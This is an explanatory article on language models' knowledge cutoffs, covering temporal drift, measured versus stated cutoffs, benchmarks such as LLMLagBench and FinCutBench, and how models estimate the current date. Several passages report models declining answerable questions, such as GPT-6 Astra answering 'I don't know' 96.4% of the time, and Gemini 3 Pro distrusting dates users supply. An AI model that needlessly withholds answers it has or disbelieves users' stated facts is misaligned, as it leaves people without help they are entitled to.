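# Knowledge cutoffs and language models' outdated picture of the world

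## What a knowledge cutoff is and how a model's knowledge ages

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developer trains it on a large collection of text, and the date when that text ends is the model's knowledge cutoff. Training and testing then take months, and people use the model for months or years after its release. In the meantime, governments change, regulators revise limits, and newer AI systems replace those described in the training text. Unless someone supplies a current document, the model answers from what it learned in training. It can therefore be wrong about who holds an office, today's date, and what AI systems, including itself, can do.

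### Training, weights and context

Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text. After each batch of predictions, the developer adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output for a given input, to make later predictions slightly better. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant, typically with example conversations and ratings of its answers. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, writes that pre-training gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 language capabilities and that post-training aimed to make it "an effective assistant". Most of a model's facts about the world come from pre-training, though later stages can add more recent ones.

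A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its weights alone. Any other information has to reach it through the context window, which is the text it can take into account at one time. This includes the user's question, the conversation so far, and any documents that someone has pasted in or a search has found. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the reference page for that company's flagship model of September 2026, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens. That is nearly 800,000 words by the conversion in Anthropic's *Models overview*, which equates 200,000 tokens with about 150,000 words. Text in the window affects the answer only while it is there and does not change the weights. The window usually opens with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the company running the service writes and the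 model receives before the user's first message. The company can include today's date in this prompt.

Developers do not continually update a model's weights as the world changes, partly because further training of a large model is often impractical and risks catastrophic forgetting, in which new data damages knowledge or abilities the model already had (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, *LLMLagBench*, 2025). Businesses that have tested their software against one model also want it to behave the same way next month. OpenAI offers them "snapshots", versions that a customer can lock in to keep performance and behavior consistent. A model's parametric knowledge therefore changes only when a new version is released.

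### Perplexity

Since a model learns by predicting text, its success at predicting a given passage is a clue to whether it met anything similar in training. Perplexity puts a number on this. Informally, it measures how surprised the model is by the passage:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ )

Here N is the number of tokens in the passage, and pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to token i given the tokens before it. Perplexity is 1 if the model predicted every token with certainty, and 100 if its predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 100 equally likely tokens.

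Suppose that each of the last two words in "The governor of Pennsylvania is Tom Wolf" is one token. If a model gives "Tom" a probability of 0.5 and then "Wolf" 0.5, the perplexity of the two words is 1/√(0.5 × 0.5) = 2. If the sentence instead ends in "Josh Shapiro", with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.1, the perplexity is 1/√(0.001 × 0.1) = 100. These probabilities are invented, but a model whose training text stops before Shapiro became governor should show a similar contrast. Pęzik and colleagues point out that the method requires the probabilities themselves, so researchers can apply it only to models whose inner workings they can access. They have to test other models by asking questions and scoring the answers.

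### Temporal drift

The two governors also serve to define what it means for a fact to go out of date. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, treat a fact as an entity paired with a relation, such as Pennsylvania and "governor of", and let the correct answer depend on time. Write a(f, t) for the correct answer to fact f at time t. For a public office this function is constant through each holder's tenure and jumps when a successor takes over. If τ is a model's cutoff, then the fact has drifted for that model when

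a(f, τ) ≠ a(f, now).

Elbadry and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older model from Meta, for which they set τ at September 2022. The governor of Pennsylvania at that date, a(f, τ), was Tom Wolf. Josh Shapiro took office in January 2023 and was still governor in April 2026, when the researchers froze their copy of Wikidata, the public database from which they took the correct answers. The two values differ, so the fact has drifted. When asked who governs Pennsylvania in 2024, the model named Wolf, which is an example of stale recall, an answer that was true in the training data but no longer is.

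Stale recall can produce an answer that was already out of date at the cutoff. When asked who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, the same model named Thomas Tuchel, who had left in 2020, before its training text ended. Elbadry and colleagues classify this error separately from the one about Wolf, but the term stale recall covers both because both answers were once true. An answer that was never true is a confabulation, such as the name the model gave for the Croatian club NK Lokomotiva, which does not appear in the record of the club's coaches.

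Whether a fact has drifted depends on the model as well as the fact. For a model with a cutoff in 2024, the governorship of Pennsylvania has not drifted. The definition also compares only two moments, the cutoff and the present. A model with a cutoff in early 2020 would name Donald Trump as president of the United States, and in 2026 it would be right, even though its training data would contain nothing about Joe Biden's term. Drift is a difference between the world and the training data, so a model may still answer correctly about a drifted fact if the user pastes in a current article.

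Offices and coaching posts are convenient test material for researchers because Wikidata records their start and end dates to the day. Elbadry and colleagues built their tests from 1,342 such facts, covering heads of government, head coaches, chairs of organizations and owners of companies. Other facts change less noticeably. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B, a later Meta model, whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per deciliter in factory workers calls for intervention. Its answer relied on older American standards, which are less protective, and omitted that the European Union had made this value its biological limit in February 2024. Their benchmark puts the model's probable cutoff at October 2023, four months before that change. The wording of such a question doesn't signal that the answer depends on the date, so a user has little reason to check.

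People also use the word drift when a provider replaces or retunes the model behind a product name without announcing it, and users notice different answers. Unlike temporal drift, this involves a change in the model's weights. The two are easy to confuse. The thread *Stealth Model Swap?* on OpenAI's community forum began when a user suspected a hidden replacement because GPT-5.5 gave June 2024 as its knowledge cutoff. A reply attributed the answer to a hallucination or, more probably, to a system prompt containing that date. Either is more plausible than a swap on this evidence alone, since models often misstate their own cutoffs. Grok-4, from the company xAI, gave Pęzik and colleagues a date a year earlier than the one xAI declares.

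The other problem, usually called data drift, is a change in a system's inputs, and it is a standard concern in ordinary machine learning. Suppose a bank trains a model on loan applications from salaried employees. Some years later, half of the applicants are freelancers, and the error rate rises because their applications differ from the training data. Temporal drift can occur without any change in the inputs. The same model can give the same answer to the same question about Pennsylvania's governor, but that answer becomes wrong when Pennsylvania inaugurates someone else.

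### What developers state

Anthropic often gives two cutoff dates for one model. It defines the "training data" cutoff as the broader date range of the data, and the "reliable knowledge" cutoff as the date through which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, was trained on public information through July 2025, but its reliable knowledge ends in January 2025. The training data may include only thin or scattered coverage of events in the six months between those dates. The earlier date is more useful for deciding whether to trust an answer.

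Even a single company can publish conflicting dates for the same model. Anthropic listed August 2025 as the reliable cutoff of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and January 2026 as the end of its training data, while its support article *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gave August 2025 as the end of training. Google DeepMind and OpenAI publish one date per model, but Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) gives a cutoff of March 2026 and notes that the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025 in some domains.

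The table below gives the stated cutoff and release dates for six models. The cutoffs and most of the release dates come from the developers' pages, including Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6* and *Claude Opus 5*. The release dates for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Astra come from two independent trackers, Jozefiak's *How stale is your AI?* (2026) and LLM Reference. Where a developer gives only a month, the last column counts from the end of that month.

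| Model | Stated cutoff | Release | Months from latest stated date to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 (reliable knowledge), July 2025 (training data) | October 15, 2025 | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | May 2025 (reliable knowledge), August 2025 (training data) | February 5, 2026 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 (both) | July 24, 2026 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026, with some domains limited to January 2025 | September 2026 | 5 |
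| GPT-6 Astra | April 30, 2026 | September 3, 2026 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | June 2026 | September 2026 | 2 to 3 |

### Knowledge age

A stated cutoff does not tell a user how old an answer is likely to be. For that one needs the knowledge age, the time between the model's effective cutoff (the date up to which it in fact shows good knowledge of a subject) and the moment of use. It is the sum of three parts:

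knowledge age = (stated cutoff − effective cutoff) + (release − stated cutoff) + (use − release)

Together, the three gaps equal the time from the effective cutoff to the date of use, but they are worth separating because they have different causes. The first, between the effective and stated cutoffs, depends on how much the training data contains about the last months before the stated cutoff, and outsiders usually have to measure it. The second, between the stated cutoff and release, depends on training and testing schedules. The third, between release and use, grows every day the model stays in service.

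In early November 2026, Claude Opus 4.6's knowledge is 17 months old, if we use Anthropic's reliable date as the effective cutoff and its training-data date as the stated one. That total includes 3 months from the effective cutoff in May 2025 to the stated cutoff in August 2025, 5 from then to the model's release in February 2026, and 9 from release to use. Anthropic promises not to retire the model before February 5, 2027, when its knowledge will be 20 months old. Claude Opus 5's knowledge is only 5 months old in the same week in November, because its two cutoff dates coincide, it was released 2 months after them, and it has been out for 3 months.

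The age of Gemini 3.8 Flash's knowledge varies by domain. Where its knowledge reaches March 2026, the age is 0 + 5 + 2 = 7 months. Where it stops at January 2025, the age is 14 + 5 + 2 = 21 months, even though Google had released the model only two months before. All of these figures rest on the developers' own statements, and outside measurements sometimes put the effective cutoff much earlier. The figures also count months, not events, so knowledge of the same age can be more outdated after a period of faster change.

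The second part of the sum, the delay from stated cutoff to release, has shortened unevenly at two of the three companies. *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)* (2026), a guide compiled largely from official pages, lists a cutoff of September 30, 2024 for OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out 10 months later, in August 2025. The delay was just under 5 months for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, and 4 months for GPT-6 Astra. At Anthropic, the change is clearest in the reliable-knowledge date, which was 8 months before release for Claude Opus 4.6 and 2 months before release for Claude Opus 5.

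At Google, by contrast, the delay between cutoff and release grew from 2 months to almost 16, according to the same guide. Google's models kept a cutoff of January 2025 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, through Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May 2026. Gemini 3.8 Flash shortened the delay to 5 months, but only in some domains.

Part of the unevenness comes from developers releasing several models in a row with the same cutoff. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026 (*Release notes*, 2026) and Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9 (TecAdmin, *November 2026 AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a June 2026 cutoff for the newer model, the same month Anthropic had listed for the older one. The delay between cutoff and release therefore doubled from 2 months to 4, and a customer who upgraded for fresher knowledge would have gained none. These comparisons also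 cover only companies that disclose their cutoffs. When Jozefiak checked 20 current models in September 2026, he found a cutoff published by the developer for 10 of them.

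## Why the last date a model knows well differs from the stated cutoff

The gap between the stated and effective cutoffs, which is the first part of the knowledge age, arises while the developer is assembling the training text. How accurately a model answers questions about a given month depends less on the date of the newest document than on how many documents describe that month and how many older ones contradict them.

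### How a training corpus comes to be older than its last document

People keep writing about an event for years, so a corpus contains relatively little about the events of its final months. An election held a month before the cutoff appears only in first reports, without the encyclopedia articles, memoirs and coverage of the next election that come later. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) provide indirect evidence of this. They counted how often the word "In" preceded each year in the public training data of the OLMo2 models, which runs to December 2023. The most frequent year was 2008 in the first stage of pre-training and 2010 in the second.

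Developers take much of their text from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly copies a large part of the public web and publishes each copy as a "dump". A dump from 2023 contains pages as they stood in 2023, including many that nobody had edited for years. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) found that such a dump includes versions of Wikipedia articles from as far back as 2016. A developer who adds the latest dump to update a corpus therefore also adds more old text.

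Before training, developers run software that removes duplicates from the corpus. It generally compares wording, so it can keep both versions of an article that differ in a few sentences. The corpus may then contain many outdated versions of the article and only one current version.

Suppose a corpus contains five versions of a football club's page, four naming the former coach and one naming the current coach. If nothing else in the pages distinguishes them, the model minimizes its prediction error by matching these frequencies, giving the former coach a probability of 0.8 and the current coach 0.2. When a user asks who coaches the club, the model is most likely to name the former coach, even though the newest document in the corpus is correct.

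### The Dated Data method

Cheng and colleagues introduced the term "effective cutoff". A model's effective cutoff for a resource, such as Wikipedia or a newspaper, is the date of the version the model matches most closely. To find it for Wikipedia, they collected monthly versions of 5,000 of the most frequently edited articles, covering April 2016 to April 2023, and computed a model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each version. Successive versions of an article share their topic and most of their wording, so a difference in perplexity between two months comes largely from the edits.

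Some months contained oddities, such as an article that had temporarily become a redirect to another page. The researchers therefore discarded the highest and lowest 2.5% of the values in each month and averaged the rest. They rescaled this average, P(m) for month m, so that they could compare models with different overall levels of perplexity:

relative perplexity(m) = (P(m) − lowest P) / (highest P − lowest P)

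The result is 0 in the month the model predicts best and 1 in the month it predicts worst. Cheng and colleagues take the month at 0 as the effective cutoff. Some curves have a broad valley instead of a sharp minimum, so their dates are only approximate.

The method gave the expected result for Pythia, GPT-J and GPT-Neo, open models trained on the Pile, a public corpus that includes a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020. All three had their minimum at about that month. Other models matched much older versions of Wikipedia than their training data would suggest. The table combines results from Cheng and colleagues with those of van Adrichem and colleagues, who repeated the method on newer models.

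| Model | Newest Wikipedia copy, web crawl or stated cutoff | Month of lowest perplexity | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | March 2020 (Wikipedia) | March 2020 | 0 |
| OLMo-7B | March 2023 (Wikipedia) | February or March 2020 | 36 to 37 |
| FalconRW-7B | February 2023 (web crawl) | January 2020 | 37 |
| RedPajama-7B | March 2023 (Wikipedia) | June 2019 | 45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 (stated) | May 2019 | 55 |
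| OLMo2-7B | December 2023 (stated) | September 2018 | 63 |

Across 13 base models, van Adrichem and colleagues found an average gap of 2.71 years between the perplexity date and the end of the training data. When they instead estimated the end date from the verb tense a model is more likely to use after a given year, they came within about 10 months on average. Both results can hold because a corpus can contain enough recent text to shift a model's use of tense while most of its copies of Wikipedia articles are old.

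To find out why the dates were so early, Cheng and colleagues searched nearly 4 trillion tokens of training data from several corpora. For each Wikipedia article, they retrieved the ten most similar documents, kept those that matched some monthly version with at most 20% of the text changed, and assigned each to the month it resembled most. In RedPajama's corpus, over 80% of these documents matched versions from before 2023, even though the corpus included a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. Most of the older versions came from Common Crawl, and perplexity was lowest around the dates of these older versions.

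The search also found duplicates that the developers had meant to remove. The builders of FalconRW's corpus had excluded Wikipedia's own site, but copies of its articles on other sites remained. C4, another widely used corpus, was supposed to keep only one copy of any repeated three-sentence passage, but it still contained two documents with the same passage that differed only in spaces and line breaks.

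Removing duplicates more thoroughly does not necessarily help. The Pile's builders deliberately included their March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, giving it more weight than the older versions from the web. When Cheng and colleagues tested a version of Pythia trained on the Pile without duplicates, the sharp minimum at March 2020 disappeared and the effective cutoff moved earlier. So a developer can make the effective cutoff later by repeating the newest version of a resource, and can accidentally undo this with a general deduplication filter.

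For news articles, by contrast, the effective cutoff agreed with the stated one in the models tested. The researchers tested models with web data ending in 2020 on *New York Times* articles, 500 for each month from January 2016 to July 2020. Perplexity rose in early 2020, about when the web data ended. Newspapers publish most articles once and do not keep revising them for years, so old versions cannot outnumber new ones in the same way.

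The models in these tests are small by current standards. The method also relies on perplexity, so researchers cannot apply it to most commercial models. Researchers have since tested commercial models with questions about dated events instead.

### Break points in knowledge of the news

Pęzik and colleagues built LLMLagBench from about 80,000 news items published between 2021 and 2025. A language model drafted about 8,400 questions from them, and the researchers selected 1,713 by hand, about seven for each week. They wanted questions that nobody could have answered before the event, such as who was fatally shot outside a New York hotel on December 4, 2024. They rejected a question about the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021 because the holiday falls on the same day every year.

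Each model had to answer briefly or write "I don't know". A second model, DeepSeek-V3, compared each answer with the reference answer and scored it 0, 1 or 2. On 500 questions, its scores agreed closely with those of two human annotators, with Cohen's kappa values of 0.81 and 0.83 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement).

The scores, in order of date, form a noisy series that should fall where the model's knowledge ends. An algorithm called PELT finds the falls by dividing the series into segments. For a change in average score, a standard version chooses the dates that minimize

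Σ (score − average score of its segment)² + β × (number of break points)

The first term is small when the scores within each segment are similar. The second adds a fixed penalty β for every break point. Without it, the algorithm could make the first term zero by giving every question its own segment. The researchers do not have to set the number of break points for each model in advance. The table compares the results for four models with the dates from the developers and from the models themselves.

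| Model | Developer's date | Model's own statement | Measured break points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |

For Grok-4, the measured date supports the cutoff stated by the developer. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the only break point comes ten months before the stated cutoff. The model's average score fell there from 0.72 to 0.19, but it declined to answer only 32% of the later questions. Asked about early 2024, it would usually have given a wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

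Claude Sonnet 4's scores drop at two points almost two years apart. Its average score was 1.25 for events before February 2023, 0.93 for events between then and December 2024, and 0.05 for later ones. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the main pre-training data may have ended in early 2023 and that later training added a smaller selection of newer text. In that case, Anthropic's stated cutoff of January 2025 is the end date of that smaller selection, and answers about 2024 deserve less trust than answers about 2022.

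This explanation is open to some doubt. In the same results, February 2023 is the first or only break point for 12 models from nine developers, including Google, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, and nine companies are unlikely to have all ended a phase of training in the same month. They may have used overlapping web data that became sparser after that date, or the questions about later events may have been harder. Harder questions cannot be the whole explanation, since Grok-4's average score was 1.67 for events up to November 2024. Without access to the training data, outsiders cannot tell which explanation applies to Claude Sonnet 4.

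### Why measured dates disagree

Different tests can give very different dates for the same model. Using LLMLagBench, Pęzik and colleagues place the end of Llama 3.3 70B's knowledge in September or October 2023, a few months before Meta's stated date of December 2023. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), Qian, Wang and colleagues place it in the second quarter of 2021, ten quarters before Meta's date. They asked for monthly American figures, such as inflation and exchange rates, along with share prices and interest-rate decisions. They left out numerical questions that a model could answer by repeating the previous month's value. The subject matter probably explains much of the difference. On average, ten news outlets had reported each story in LLMLagBench, while few documents mention a company's share price at the end of a particular month.

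The dates can also differ because a model's accuracy declines over several months, and researchers have to choose which point on that curve to call the cutoff. In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) asked recent models 9,000 multiple-choice questions about financial facts, 200 for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. They fitted each model's monthly accuracy with a line that starts flat, falls steadily and then flattens at a lower level, and took the first month at the lower level as the cutoff. To check whether the later questions were simply harder, they tested four older Qwen2.5 models that could not have known the answers. Accuracy fell by 3.3 percentage points for these models and by 46.8 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

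The boundaries look favorable to the developers. Gemini 3.8 Flash's boundary fell in March 2026 and Claude Haiku 5.5's in June 2026, the months their developers state. Claude Haiku 4.5's boundary, a less stable estimate, fell in February 2025. That matches Anthropic's reliable-knowledge date and is five months before its training-data date. The boundaries for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both fell in June 2026, respectively two and four months after the dates OpenAI states. According to OpenAI's documentation, some of Astra's training data was collected as late as August 2026, which may explain its later boundary.

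However, a boundary defined this way marks the end of the decline in accuracy. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy began to fall in October 2025, eight months before its boundary and its stated cutoff. GPT-5.6 Sol's began to fall in November 2025, three months before OpenAI's date. If the effective cutoff is the last date a model knows well, the start of the decline is the better estimate, and both models' effective cutoffs are earlier than their stated ones. OpenAI's date for Sol falls partway through the decline, while Anthropic's date for Haiku 5.5 falls at the end, so customers can't directly compare the two models by their stated cutoffs.

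Even within finance, the last date a model knows well varies with the questions asked. For Claude Haiku 5.5, it was March 2026 on market movements and August 2026 on economic policy, although August was at the edge of the period that Li and colleagues could test. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it was March 2026 on questions in English about the American market and June 2026 on questions in Chinese about the Chinese market.

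The wording of a question can also make a model look more outdated than it is. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tests knowledge of Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, which merged local units. Most models that knew of the reform still answered with the old unit when the question didn't mention the reform, perhaps because there is so much older text about it, but gave the new unit when the question did. A cutoff measured with questions that don't mention such changes may therefore be earlier than the weights' actual cutoff, though it is still a fair measure of what a user who types an old address will receive.

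### Models' statements of their own cutoff

Asking a model for its cutoff is the easiest way to get a date, but one of the least reliable. Pęzik and colleagues list 23 models for which they had both the developer's date and the model's own statement. The model's date was earlier than the developer's in 17 cases, the same in six and later in none. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, gave September 2022, while the developer's date was April 2024.

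The difference probably has several causes. A model has no access to a record of its own training. Its pre-training text was written before the model existed, so it is unlikely to state that model's cutoff. The text also contains little about the last few months before the cutoff, which makes an earlier date look plausible. However, the text does include statements about older models' cutoffs. The two GPT-OSS models, OpenChat 3.5 and, in one of its two answers, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave their cutoff as September 2021, which was the cutoff of GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT. They may well have learned this date from the many ChatGPT answers that people posted online. Pęzik and colleagues also suggest that OpenAI may have trained GPT-OSS-120B to be very cautious in its claims about what it knows.

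A model that states its cutoff correctly may be repeating its prompt. Four of the six models that agreed with their developers were Llama models from Meta. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) describes how Llama's chat template, the fixed text that software wraps around a conversation, can include a line giving December 2023 as the cutoff. Templates for several other model families contain a similar line. A Llama model that repeats this line provides no independent evidence of what it knows. Models can also overestimate how far their knowledge extends. In tests by Qian and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B claimed to know financial facts up to early 2023, seven quarters past the point where its accuracy had fallen to chance.

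A mistaken belief about the cutoff can affect a model's other answers. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked the August 2024 version of GPT-4o when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023. The model answered that there was no public record of a specific meeting. OpenAI states a cutoff of October 2023 for this model, and the model gave the same date itself. When the researchers added a system prompt stating that its knowledge cutoff was November 2023, the model correctly answered that the two had met on November 15, 2023, at a summit in San Francisco.

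The example suggests that GPT-4o had learned something from after its stated cutoff but did not give it because it treated October as the limit. Paleka and colleagues say they cannot confirm this, since newspapers were already discussing a possible visit by Xi in October 2023 and the model could have guessed the most likely date.

Li and colleagues found the same kind of reticence on a larger scale. When GPT-6 Astra had to choose one of four options, it answered 53.8% of the questions about January to September 2026 correctly, about twice the rate expected from guessing. When it could also answer "I don't know", it did so 96.4% of the time. It must have declined over 90% of the questions about January to April, the months before its stated cutoff of April 30, 2026, even if all the questions it did answer were about those months. A test that accepts "I don't know" can measure a model's caution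 as well as its knowledge, which is why Pęzik and colleagues record refusals separately.

Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a margin of a few months after the stated cutoff when testing whether a model can predict events it has not read about. The release date is a safer limit, but the system prompt can still contain newer facts. Anthropic's system prompt for one version of Claude with a November 2024 cutoff reportedly included the fact that Donald Trump had been inaugurated on January 20, 2025. That model could name the president correctly without having learned the fact in training.

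## How a model judges the current date, and why it may disbelieve the present

A model's weights contain no clock, so it can get today's date only from its context window. If the date isn't there, its answers depend on an impression of the present formed during training. Van Adrichem and colleagues at Stanford University measured that impression in two ways. They found that the two measures have different origins, and that changing one usually doesn't change the other.

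### Two measures of the current year

The first measure uses grammar. Writers put past years in the past tense and coming years in the future tense, so a model trained on their text should continue "In 1960 there" with "was" and "In 2060 there" with "will". Van Adrichem and colleagues gave each model the words "In [year] there" for every year from 1950 to 2050 and recorded the probabilities of five possible next words. "Was" and "were" counted as past, and "is", "are" and "will" as present or future. The tense-based year is the first one in which the balance tips:

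tense-based year = first year y for which p(was, were) < p(is, are, will) after "In y there"

As an invented example, suppose a model gives the past forms a probability of 0.6 and the others 0.3 after "In 2022 there", but 0.4 and 0.5 after "In 2023 there". Its tense-based year is then 2023. In all 13 base models in the study, the five words together accounted for more than 90% of the probability on average. Other sentence patterns gave consistent results.

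The second measure is the year a model outputs when prompted for the current year. The researchers used ten prompts, such as a request for a story that opens with the current year, and averaged the answers. They gave base models the opening of such a story to continue.

The tense-based year matched the year the training data ended for four of the 13 base models, was one or two years too early for eight, and was a year too late for one. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average error from 0.85 to 0.75 years. OLMo2-7B accounted for over half of the remaining error, because its verbs did not switch until January 2029, five years after its data ended. All of these models are small, with at most 20 billion weights, and their data ends between 2020 and 2023.

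Perplexity was much further off for the same models, so van Adrichem and colleagues present verb tense as the better proxy. That is fair for estimating when the data ends. The perplexity date is still the better guide to how fresh a model's encyclopedic knowledge is, because verb tense doesn't indicate which version of an article the model knows best.

The two measures also develop at different points in training. The table covers OLMo2-1B's two stages of pre-training and its supervised fine-tuning, the first step of post-training, in which a model learns from example conversations.

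| Stage of training | Tense-based year | Year named when asked | Spread across the ten prompts | Probability given to the named year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, stage 1 | 2021 | 2015 | 2.3 years | 4.3% |
| Pre-training, stage 2 | 2023 | 2011 | 15 years | 6.1% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 2023 to 2024 | 2023 | 0 | 60% |

The tense-based year comes from the pre-training text. The researchers counted how often each verb form followed "In [year] there" in samples of that text, and the counts alone implied a current year of 2020 for the first stage and 2024 for the second. Later training barely changed the tense-based year.

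The stated year, by contrast, hardly exists before fine-tuning. The base model named different years for different prompts and gave each a low probability. To test the effect of fine-tuning, van Adrichem and colleagues repeated it with altered conversations. When they removed every example that contained a number of 1000 or more, the model consistently named 2021. With the original examples it named 2023, and when they added 200 to every four-digit number it named 2223. An assistant's answer to "What year is it?" therefore depends heavily on the years in its example conversations. If a developer reused conversations from 2023 to fine-tune a model for release in 2026, the assistant would probably answer 2023.

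### Attempts to move the model's present

The easiest way to change a model's idea of the current year is to write the year into the system prompt. Van Adrichem and colleagues did this for each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250, using a version of OLMo2-1B whose fine-tuning had included such a line. When asked the year, the model gave the one in the prompt 94.6% of the time, but its tense-based year matched the prompt in only six of the 351 cases (1.7%). Even those six may be little more than coincidence. The tense-based year always fell between 2019 and 2030, so at most 12 of the 351 could have matched.

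Fine-tuning on prompts with a date line helped the model name the right year. A version of the same model fine-tuned without date lines was right only 50.7% of the time and was off by almost seven years on average.

Results varied more among nine newer models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 families. Qwen3.5-27B named the prompted year every time, and its verbs matched that year for 53.3% of the target years, the highest share in the study. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B also named the year every time, but its verbs matched for only 1.1%. Gemma 3 27B named the prompted year in only 29.6% of cases. The study did not include the largest commercial models, and one result of 53.3% is too little evidence to show whether size solves the problem.

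Changing the weights did not reliably move both measures either. Fine-tuning on conversations with shifted years set the stated year accurately for eight targets between 1988 and 2223, but the year implied by verb tense matched only for the 2029 target. For the 2223 target, the tense switched at 2022. The researchers then tried weight editing, which alters a small part of a model to change one association. An edit aimed at verb tense brought the tense-based year within six years of every target, but the stated year stayed at 2022 or 2023. An edit aimed at the stated year set it exactly but did not change the tense-based year.

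Experiments on the internals of OLMo2-7B suggest why. When the researchers replaced part of the model's internal representation of one year with the same part for another year, the verb changed to suit the new year. The relevant part was always above the last token of the year. They found no such consistent location for the year the model states when asked for the current one. Switching off parts of the network had different effects depending on whether the prompt was "What is the current year?" or "Current year:".

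A model whose verb tenses lag behind the present can still reason well about dates. The grammatical test measures only the model's prediction of the next word, before it has had any chance to compare two dates. An assistant that first writes down today's date and the date of an election can work out that the election is over. In a forum thread, *Gemini api 2.5 flash does old web search*, a user reported that the model did roughly this. It reasoned that the American election of November 2024 must have taken place because the date was October 24, 2025. It then declined to name the winner, so it judged the date correctly but failed to access the result.

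The lag may matter more in fluent writing where nothing prompts the model to compare dates, such as a summary that describes last year's budget as upcoming. Van Adrichem and colleagues did not test summaries or other long texts, so the size of this effect is unknown. Their results do show that a common check, in which a developer writes the date into the prompt and then asks the model for it, tests only whether the model can repeat the date.

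### Estimating the date without a calendar

Whether a model receives the date depends on the software around it. In *Importance of Time Information in Gemini and Current Time Handling*, tanaikech (2025) asked Gemini for the date through a Python script and through Google AI Studio, a web page where developers try out models. Both times it replied that it had no clock and could not know the date. It could use the correct date once the script supplied the time in the system instruction. Users in another thread, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right date in Google's consumer service but insisted in AI Studio that it was May 2024. One person replied that the difference came from the consumer service's tools, which include search.

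Anthropic's consumer apps also begin every conversation with a system prompt, which supplies information such as the current date, according to the company's *System Prompts* (2026). These prompts do not apply to the API, the interface through which other companies' programs use the model. Those programs have to supply the date themselves, and some do not.

A model without a date could still do better than answer "I don't know" or name the last year in its training data. It can start from its cutoff and add two typical intervals:

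estimated date = cutoff + usual delay to release + ½ × usual time in service

The ½ is there because the average question comes halfway between a model's release and its retirement, assuming users ask questions at a steady rate.

Google gives Gemini 3 Pro a cutoff of January 2025. Conffab's *Building SDKs in the Agentic Era*, a summary of a conference talk by a developer of Google's programming tools, puts the delay between freezing the data and releasing the model at six to twelve months, with a midpoint of nine. It is reasonable to assume 12 months in service, since Anthropic promised to keep Claude Opus 4.6 available for at least that long. Adding the nine-month delay and half the time in service (9 + 6 = 15 months) to the end of January 2025 gives an estimated current date of the end of April 2026.

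Under the same assumptions, the model would be in service from the end of October 2025 to the end of October 2026. Two of those 12 months fall in 2025 and ten in 2026, so there is a 17% chance that the current year is 2025 and an 83% chance that it is 2026. The chance that it is still 2024 is zero.

Google released Gemini 3 on November 18, 2025 (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*), and shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview on March 9, 2026 (Google, *Gemini 3 Developer Guide*). The midpoint between those dates was the middle of January 2026, so the estimate is three and a half months too late. Using the training cutoff as the current date would give an answer almost a year too early.

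The estimate depends on the two intervals. With a six-month delay before release and four months in service, the estimate for the same model moves back to the end of September 2025. With 12 months for each, it moves forward to the end of July 2026. A model also has to take these intervals from training text about earlier models, and the intervals change. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came out six and a half months after its reliable cutoff, but Claude Opus 4.7 came out only two and a half months after its own. If Opus 4.7 had used Sonnet 4.6's delay, its estimate would have been four months too late.

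Models tend to place their own cutoff too early because the last few months before it are thinly covered in their training data. An estimate of the cutoff should therefore start from the most recent events a model can recall in some detail and add a few months. Any dated text in the conversation also sets a lower limit on the current date. If a user pastes in an error log from March 3, 2026, the current date is that day or later, though probably not much later.

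### When a model rejects the date it is given

The estimate matters most when a user mentions a date long after the cutoff. Gemini 3 Pro often found such dates suspicious, which a model has no reason to do if it expects to be in use a year or so after its cutoff.

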